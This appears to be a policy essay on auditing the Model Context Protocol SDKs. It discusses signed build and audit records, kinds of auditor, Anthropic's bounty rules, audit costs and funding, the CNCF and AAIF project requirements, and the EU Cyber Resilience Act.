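Continuous fuzzing needs less human attention. Google's OSS-Fuzz provides free computing to the open-source projects it accepts, so the main work is writing the tests and dealing with the results. But a test written for the older protocol would begin with a handshake that the new version doesn't have. A server that supports only the new version would reject that handshake, and the fuzzer could run for months while testing little more than the rejection. Maintainers therefore have to check after each revision which code the tests still reach.

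Signed records address a narrower question, which is whether the package that a developer installs came from the code that the auditors read. They would work like this:

1. The project's build service makes the package from one commit. It then signs a statement containing the package's hash and the commit.
2. The auditors sign a statement that they reviewed that commit, with the scope and a link to their report.
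3. The developer's tools calculate the hash of the downloaded package, find the matching build statement, and follow the commit to the audit.

If someone changes the package after the build, its hash no longer matches. The XZ Utils attacker would have had to put the modified build script in the public repository or tamper with the build service. The npm and PyPI package registries already support build statements, so the first step takes little work beyond setup. The second would require audit firms and the projects to agree on a format that tools can read.

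A valid signature does not show that the code is safe or that the auditors were competent. It would also stop matching at the next release, so most users would soon have a package with no audit attached. The auditors' statement would be more useful if it listed a hash for every file they had read. A tool could then report, for example, that 180 of the 200 audited files were unchanged in the installed version, and name the other 20. The next reviewer could start with those 20, though even an unchanged file can become unsafe if it relied on a check in one of them.

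These records work for packages that developers install themselves. But the user of a remote server never receives the package, so the operator could publish accurate records for one program and run a different one.

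## Who should perform, pay for and require audits

Auditing the ten MCP SDKs for every protocol revision would take about three people working full time, and no organization has publicly taken on this work. Seven kinds of auditor could do some of it, but those who know the code best have the most to lose from an unfavorable report.

### Seven kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Knowledge of the code | Independence | Cost to the project | Access | Duty to publish |
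| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintainers or founding company | Highest | Lowest | Staff time | Full | Only what their own policy promises |
| Firm they hire | Has to learn it | Limited, because the client may hire it again | High | Full, with maintainers to answer questions | Depends on the contract |
| Firm chosen by a nonprofit | Has to learn it | Better | Often none, if a fund pays | Full | Usually part of the arrangement |
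| Academics | Varies | Good | None | Public code | None, but they need publications |
| Security vendors | Varies, often strong on attacks | Mixed | None | Public code and live products | None, but they want publicity |
| Bounty hunters | Deep in a few places | Good | A reward for each valid flaw | Public code | None, and bounty rules may delay it |
| Public bodies | Usually hire a firm | Free of commercial pressure | None | Same as the firm they hire | Depends on the program |

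The maintainers know why each piece of code exists and can fix a flaw on the day they find it. Anthropic, which created MCP, also has strong models and products that rely on the protocol. In October it launched free scans for open-source projects and presented them as part of a long-term commitment to securing shared software (Anthropic, 2026). But people tend to overlook their own mistakes, and a company that finds a serious flaw in its own design can choose how to describe it. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November, which gives it another reason to avoid alarming reports.

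An outside firm doesn't share the maintainers' assumptions and has usually found vulnerabilities in similar software before. The published audit of Gradio shows that hiring one can work well. The weakness of this arrangement is that the client picks the firm, agrees the scope and may have more work to offer.

A nonprofit such as OSTIF weakens that connection. OSTIF worked with eight audit firms and ten funding bodies in 2025, so a firm can't secure its next contract just by being lenient with one project. But OSTIF needs projects to keep agreeing to audits and funders to keep paying for them, so it has its own reason to present each audit as a success. Its announcement of the ExecuTorch audit left out the auditors' warning about untrusted models.

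Academics have no product to sell and describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. Their work can be cheap, as the comparison of all ten SDKs was. But academic publishing rewards new methods and high counts of findings, such as the 1,265 potential risks in that study, so researchers gain little from checking whether last year's fixes still work.

Security vendors pay for their own research and often test real products. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP and bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. Fixes were available for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but not yet for many of those it had reported privately.

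Vendors also sell more when people are worried. Alt Security shared its findings with Newsweek days after Anthropic's stock market debut. Newsweek's headline placed the flaws in "Anthropic tech", although the researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems. In April, Tom's Hardware repeated OX Security's loose figures for downloads and servers in its opening paragraph.

Bounty hunters cost a project very little until they find something, and some are very skilled. The tester known as Belt traced a login weakness in MCP that ordinary tests had missed. But bounty hunters have no reason to cover the whole codebase or to record checks that found nothing.

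Public bodies can pay for work that no company will fund. Their main conflict of interest is that some governments keep software flaws secret to use them for spying. The US National Security Agency, which published advice on MCP in May 2026, also breaks into foreign computer systems. A public body that does its own audits would need to promise to send every finding to the maintainers. Most public funders avoid the problem by paying an outside firm to do the audit.

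A firm chosen by a nonprofit seems the best main auditor for the MCP SDKs, because it would have full access and neither Anthropic nor the maintainers would have picked it. There would still be long gaps between audits, when only maintainers, vendors and bounty hunters would be looking for vulnerabilities.

### Does Anthropic still pay for SDK flaws?

Under an older Model Context Protocol (MCP) security policy in the repository of example servers, Anthropic's bug bounty used to apply "exclusively to the MCP SDKs maintained by Anthropic" and not to the example servers.

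The newer Model Context Protocol policy in the same repository instead sends reports of SDK flaws to GitHub. For the Java SDK, localden's *Update SECURITY.md to use GitHub Security Advisories* replaced a link to Anthropic's page on HackerOne, a site that hosts bounty and disclosure programs, with GitHub's private reporting process. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic closed the disclosure program at the old link and directed researchers to its bug bounty.

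The bounty rules Anthropic published that day mention neither MCP nor its SDKs. Both could still be eligible, because programs on HackerOne can list eligible software separately from the rules. But MCP's reporting instructions don't offer a reward either, so a researcher who finds an SDK flaw can't count on one.

Even if the SDKs are still eligible, the rules suit them badly. The rules normally exclude denial of service, so the October flaw that let one request crash a TypeScript server would probably earn nothing. A report that leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation may earn $100. OX Security's complaint about stdio led to such a change.

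The rules also allow only one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. For a single product, this sensibly stops people from splitting one mistake into ten reports. But with ten separate SDKs, someone who finds a flaw in the Go version may earn nothing extra for checking the other nine. A bounty designed for MCP could pay a smaller sum for each additional SDK the researcher shows to be affected. That would have suited the missing DNS rebinding protection, which affected at least five SDKs.

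### What an audit costs

OSTIF's totals for 2025 are 24 published audits, 231 findings with security impact, and $2.8 million. The average amount per audit depends heavily on what one counts. The same is true of the CNCF's audit program, which OSTIF manages.

| 2025 total | Divided by | Result |
| --- | --- | ---: |
| OSTIF, $2.8 million | 24 published audits | $117,000 |
| OSTIF, $2.8 million | 49 projects that received a direct security review | $57,000 |
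| CNCF, $500,000 or more | Eight audits described in the program's report | $63,000 or more |
| CNCF, $500,000 or more | 13 audits completed or in progress | $38,000 or more |

None of these figures is the price of an audit. About 13% of OSTIF's $2.8 million was overhead. The other 87%, or about $2.4 million, paid for the audits and also for choosing the firms, settling disputes, working on fixes and publishing the reports. Some projects also received better fuzz tests. Spending and audits can't be matched exactly by year either, because OSTIF had 25 engagements under way in January 2026, some of which may have used 2025 money.

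The audits also differ in size. One in the CNCF program covered a single component of Istio, which manages traffic between services, and had three findings. Another covered the main code of KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines on Kubernetes, and had 15. The CNCF and OSTIF totals can't be added together, since the CNCF's money is probably part of OSTIF's $2.8 million.

Cost per finding is even less useful. It was about $12,000 for OSTIF in 2025, but 181 of the 231 findings were low-severity or informational, and a firm could lower its cost per finding by reporting more trivial problems. The number of serious flaws fixed is a better measure of what the money achieved. Projects fixed all 16 critical and high-severity findings, all 34 medium ones and 80% of the rest.

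Based on the four results, one round of audits for all ten MCP SDKs, at $38,000 to $117,000 each, would cost roughly $400,000 to $1.2 million. Divided equally among the AAIF's 305 members, that is about $1,300 to $3,800 per member. Repeating the round for every protocol revision, at 2.4 a year, would cost $0.9 million to $2.8 million a year. The upper figure equals OSTIF's total spending in 2025, so full audits of every SDK for every revision are unlikely. The companies that use MCP could easily afford a single round.

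### The $12.5 million in grants

On 17 March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security. The donors were Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), both part of the Linux Foundation, manage the money. Alpha-Omega paid for the ExecuTorch audit, and OpenSSF paid for curl's audit in 2022.

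The funding is mainly meant to help maintainers handle reports, rather than to pay for audits. The announcement says maintainers face an unprecedented number of reports, many from automated systems, and lack the people and tools to sort them and fix the flaws they describe. The managers plan to work directly with maintainers on this. In the same announcement, Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman warned that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem, and he expected more from OpenSSF's help with sorting reports.

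Some of the money could still reach auditors. Alpha-Omega had made over 70 grants by then, worth more than $20 million, and its co-founder Michael Winser said that paying for audits and placing security experts inside projects had worked. One round of audits for the ten SDKs would take 3% to 9% of the new grants. But an audit that produces 200 more findings could make matters worse for maintainers who are already behind, so it would make sense for a grant to pay for fixing the flaws as well as finding them.

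The seven donors represent five corporate groups, because Microsoft owns GitHub and DeepMind is part of Google. All five groups belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), according to its *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF*, and Anthropic created MCP. If this fund paid for an audit of the SDKs, the money would therefore come from the companies that depend most on a good result.

Company funding is less of a problem than it sounds, because the companies would be paying for a service they need, and pooling the money makes it harder for any one of them to influence the report. The Linux Foundation's role deserves more attention. It is the parent of the AAIF, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, so it would be on both sides of the contract. Having OSTIF choose the firm and publishing the contract terms with the report would address most of that conflict.

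### Government funding

Germany's federally funded Sovereign Tech Agency pays for the maintenance and security of widely used open-source software. It funded an audit of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. OSTIF arranged the audit, Quarkslab reviewed the most critical parts of the source code, and the PHP Foundation published the results in April 2025. The official PHP SDK for MCP runs on that code, but the audit didn't cover the SDK.

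The European Commission did something similar in 2016, when it paid for reviews of the password manager KeePass and the Apache web server after asking the public which software to examine. Governments have also paid for research less directly connected to audits, including DARPA's competition and the University of Delaware survey of MCP servers.

Public money is most useful for widely used software with little funding, such as OpenSSL before Heartbleed. MCP differs because some of the world's richest companies depend on it and already fund the foundation that hosts it. A government agency could reasonably expect them to pay for auditing the SDKs, and spend its own money on the volunteer-run libraries that the SDKs depend on. The best argument for publicly funding an MCP audit is independence, because an agency with no product to sell could commission a review of the design itself, including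 the stdio decision that Anthropic and OX Security disagree about.

### What the CNCF requires

The CNCF, which hosts Kubernetes, has three levels for active projects: Sandbox, Incubating and Graduated. A project has to get an outside security review before it can graduate. The CNCF's Technical Oversight Committee assigns one or more members to check the evidence, interview users and recommend a decision.

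CNCF's *$PROJECT Graduation Due Diligence*, the form that these members fill in, requires:

- a third-party security review, with a plan for the moderate and low findings;
- a documented way to report flaws, and named people to handle them;
- a written self-assessment of the project's security;
- access controls on the code, such as two-factor login;
- a passing badge from OpenSSF, which a project earns by answering questions about its practices.

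CNCF's *TOC Due Diligence Guide* adds that the project must have resolved all critical and high findings. A committee member who maintains the project, is paid to work on it, has a large financial interest in it or merely works for the same organization can help judge it only alongside a colleague without such a conflict. These conflict-of-interest rules don't cover the audit firm.

NATS, a messaging system, has completed the whole process. Its audit in the 2025 program had ten findings, none above medium severity, and the CNCF announced NATS's graduation on 10 November 2026.

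From 2021 to 2025, OSTIF audited 20 graduated and 13 incubating CNCF projects, which it describes as 48% of all CNCF projects. That percentage presumably excludes the Sandbox, where audits aren't required, since 33 is 48% of about 69. The audits found 131 critical and high-severity issues, about four per project, and the projects fixed them all. Nobody knows how many of these issues the projects would have found on their own, but the audit requirement evidently leads to fixes for serious security issues.

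The rule has three gaps that would matter for MCP.

The CNCF's audit requirement for graduation might not cover the MCP SDKs. When committee members review a project, they include subprojects packaged with it and leave out separate ones. SDKs are an example of separate subprojects in the CNCF guide, and members are supposed to mark these as not evaluated. Under the guide, a specification can also graduate if at least one implementation exists, even one that belongs to somebody else. The MCP specification could therefore probably graduate without an audit of any of the ten SDKs, which contain most of the code.

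The CNCF also does no further due diligence on projects after they graduate, although their code keeps changing. MCP dropped sessions less than two years after its release, so an audit that earned it permanent status in 2025 would have covered a rather different protocol.

The wording of the CNCF criteria has also become looser. An older version required an independent audit "with results published" and of similar scope and quality to an example. The current form requires only a third-party security review. In practice OSTIF publishes the reports, but a project could satisfy the current wording with a short private review.

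### What the AAIF asks of its projects

The AAIF, which hosts MCP, borrowed much of its structure from the CNCF. It had two phases for active projects, Growth and Impact, and both required large-scale use in production. On 1 September 2026, Manik Surtani, the AAIF's chief technology officer and one of its founders, announced a Sandbox phase for younger projects (*Catch Them Early*, 2026).

| Phase | Use | People | Plans | Security requirement in Surtani's account |
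| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox | A working implementation, with early outside interest or a good case for why it should exist | A named, active maintainer | A check after six months, and an application for Growth within twelve | None |
| Growth | In production at two unaffiliated organizations | Contributions from at least two organizations over six months | A growth plan that a committee member accepts | None |
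| Impact | Wide-scale use | A higher bar than for Growth | The project's own definition of impact, from its growth plan | None |

Surtani describes three criteria that become stricter at each phase: adoption, community and commitment to the foundation. Security isn't one of them. Sandbox projects get standard infrastructure but, in Surtani's words, "No funding, no marketing, no scanning." This suggests that later-phase projects may get some scanning, though an automated scan would not be an audit.

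In its advice to applicants, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) says it looks for projects that are ready to operate in the open "with clear governance and security practices", but it doesn't define those practices or ask for an outside review. The foundation also has a working group that aims to set a benchmark for secure agents and develop methods for testing them against attacks. That work could eventually become a requirement.

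Surtani's reason for the Sandbox is persuasive. Agent software is only about two years old, and a foundation that accepts only established projects will find the next important one too late to influence how it is run. Surtani also thinks that a suddenly popular project with one maintainer is in the riskiest position in open source. Such a project is a natural candidate for the Sandbox, but the foundation offers no scanning to projects there. Providing a free scan and a documented way to report flaws would cost little compared with an audit.

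The lack of an audit requirement matters more at the top level. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) adopted the CNCF's requirement for widespread use, but Surtani describes no equivalent of the CNCF's requirement for an outside code review. According to Surtani, MCP, A2A and goose easily met the old entry requirements, and they did so without a published audit. The AAIF hosted ten projects by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

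### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, a European Union law on the security of products that contain software, entered into force in December 2024. The duty to report certain flaws starts on 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Foundations have been preparing for the law, and OpenSSF now offers separate guides for maintainers, stewards and manufacturers.

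The Act defines a manufacturer as a company that sells such a product in the EU under its own name. This would include the maker of a paid desktop application built on an MCP SDK. From December 2027, the manufacturer must assess the product's risks, ship it with secure default settings, list its software components, and fix flaws for as long as it supports the product. It must also take care that third-party components, including free ones, don't make the product insecure, and report any flaw it finds in a component to the component's maintainer.

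The reporting duty covers severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting, even in products sold before the main rules begin. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its application must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of finding out and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

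A flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't trigger this duty. A manufacturer would therefore have to report the five TypeScript SDK flaws from October 2026 only if it learned of attacks on its own product. The Act doesn't make an auditor's ordinary findings public.

Open-source stewards have lighter duties. A steward is an organization, other than a manufacturer, that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. The Linux Foundation seems to fit this description for MCP. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development. These duties appear to begin in December 2027, since the part of the Act about stewards isn't among those that take effect early. The authorities can't fine stewards, but they can fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover,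 whichever is higher.

The Act lets manufacturers assess most products themselves and requires outside assessment only for some of the more sensitive categories. It doesn't require anyone to audit an MCP SDK. Many remote MCP servers may fall outside the Act, because it covers online services mainly when a product needs them in order to work.

The Act may still lead to audits, because it makes companies responsible for components they didn't write. If 1,000 manufacturers each spent one day checking an MCP SDK, they would use 1,000 working days, and none would get far enough to find a flaw like the one that sent replies to the wrong client. Auditing all ten SDKs would take 275 working days, based on the earlier estimate of 55 engineer-weeks. One audit that the manufacturers paid for together would cost less and be much more thorough.

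The Act provides for something close to this by allowing the European Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programs, in which developers, users or other third parties assess open-source software against some or all of the Act's requirements. A manufacturer could use the attestation as part of its own checks. An attestation is a statement that software meets certain requirements, so it would have the same limits as any certification unless it was based on a code review. The Commission has to work out the details, and the value of an attestation will depend largely on whether the Commission asks for evidence such as a published audit report.

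### For and against an audit requirement

The main argument for making audits compulsory is that every company using MCP would benefit from an audit whether or not it paid, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. MCP went two years without a published audit even though its users could easily have afforded one. A foundation can solve this by requiring an audit and sharing the cost. The CNCF's audits led to fixes for about four serious issues per project, which suggests that an audit of MCP would also find problems.

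**Cost** is a strong objection to requiring audits of small projects, but a weak one for MCP itself. If a volunteer had to find $50,000 before the AAIF would host a useful tool, the tool would probably stay outside the foundation and get no review. This is a reason for the foundation to pay, and to require an audit only for Impact status.

**Delay** is more serious. According to the CNCF, moving up a level takes 5 to 15 months, and the process largely stops for the four weeks before each of its two main conferences. The audit takes up only part of that time. MCP has had a new revision about every five months, so one to three revisions might come out during a single application. Holding back releases until auditors had finished would be worse, because it would delay security fixes. The July revision, for example, fixed a vulnerability in the login procedure. Projects should therefore need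 an audit to move up a level, but not to publish a release.

**Box-ticking** is the hardest objection to answer. A project that needs an audit to keep its status has a reason to want a short one of its safest code. Quarkslab's second audit of Notary was a legitimate review of a few new features, but a project could choose an equally narrow scope to avoid trouble. The OpenSSF badge shows how a requirement can become box-ticking. LF Energy, another Linux Foundation body, asks projects to earn the passing badge, which it says has about 65 criteria, before they leave its Sandbox. The standard text on badge pages such as OpenSSF's *agentic-security-harness* says that projects certify themselves and that no set of practices can guarantee software without flaws. The badge helps ensure that a project has a way to receive reports, but it can't show that anyone has looked for flaws.

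An audit rule can avoid some of this by specifying what counts as an audit. For MCP, it would have to name the SDKs, since the CNCF's wording might leave them out. It could require auditors to publish their scope, hours and unfixed findings, and require someone other than the maintainers to choose the code to examine. A project's audited status would also need to expire, say after two years or at the next major revision of its protocol, and the project would then have the changes reviewed.

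A careless firm could meet every one of these conditions and still do a poor audit. But outsiders could see that the review had been short or narrow, which they can't do when the only requirement is that a review took place. Surtani has invited public criticism of the AAIF's new policy and promised to publish yearly counts of the projects it accepts, promotes and archives. The foundation could also report how many projects have a current, published audit.
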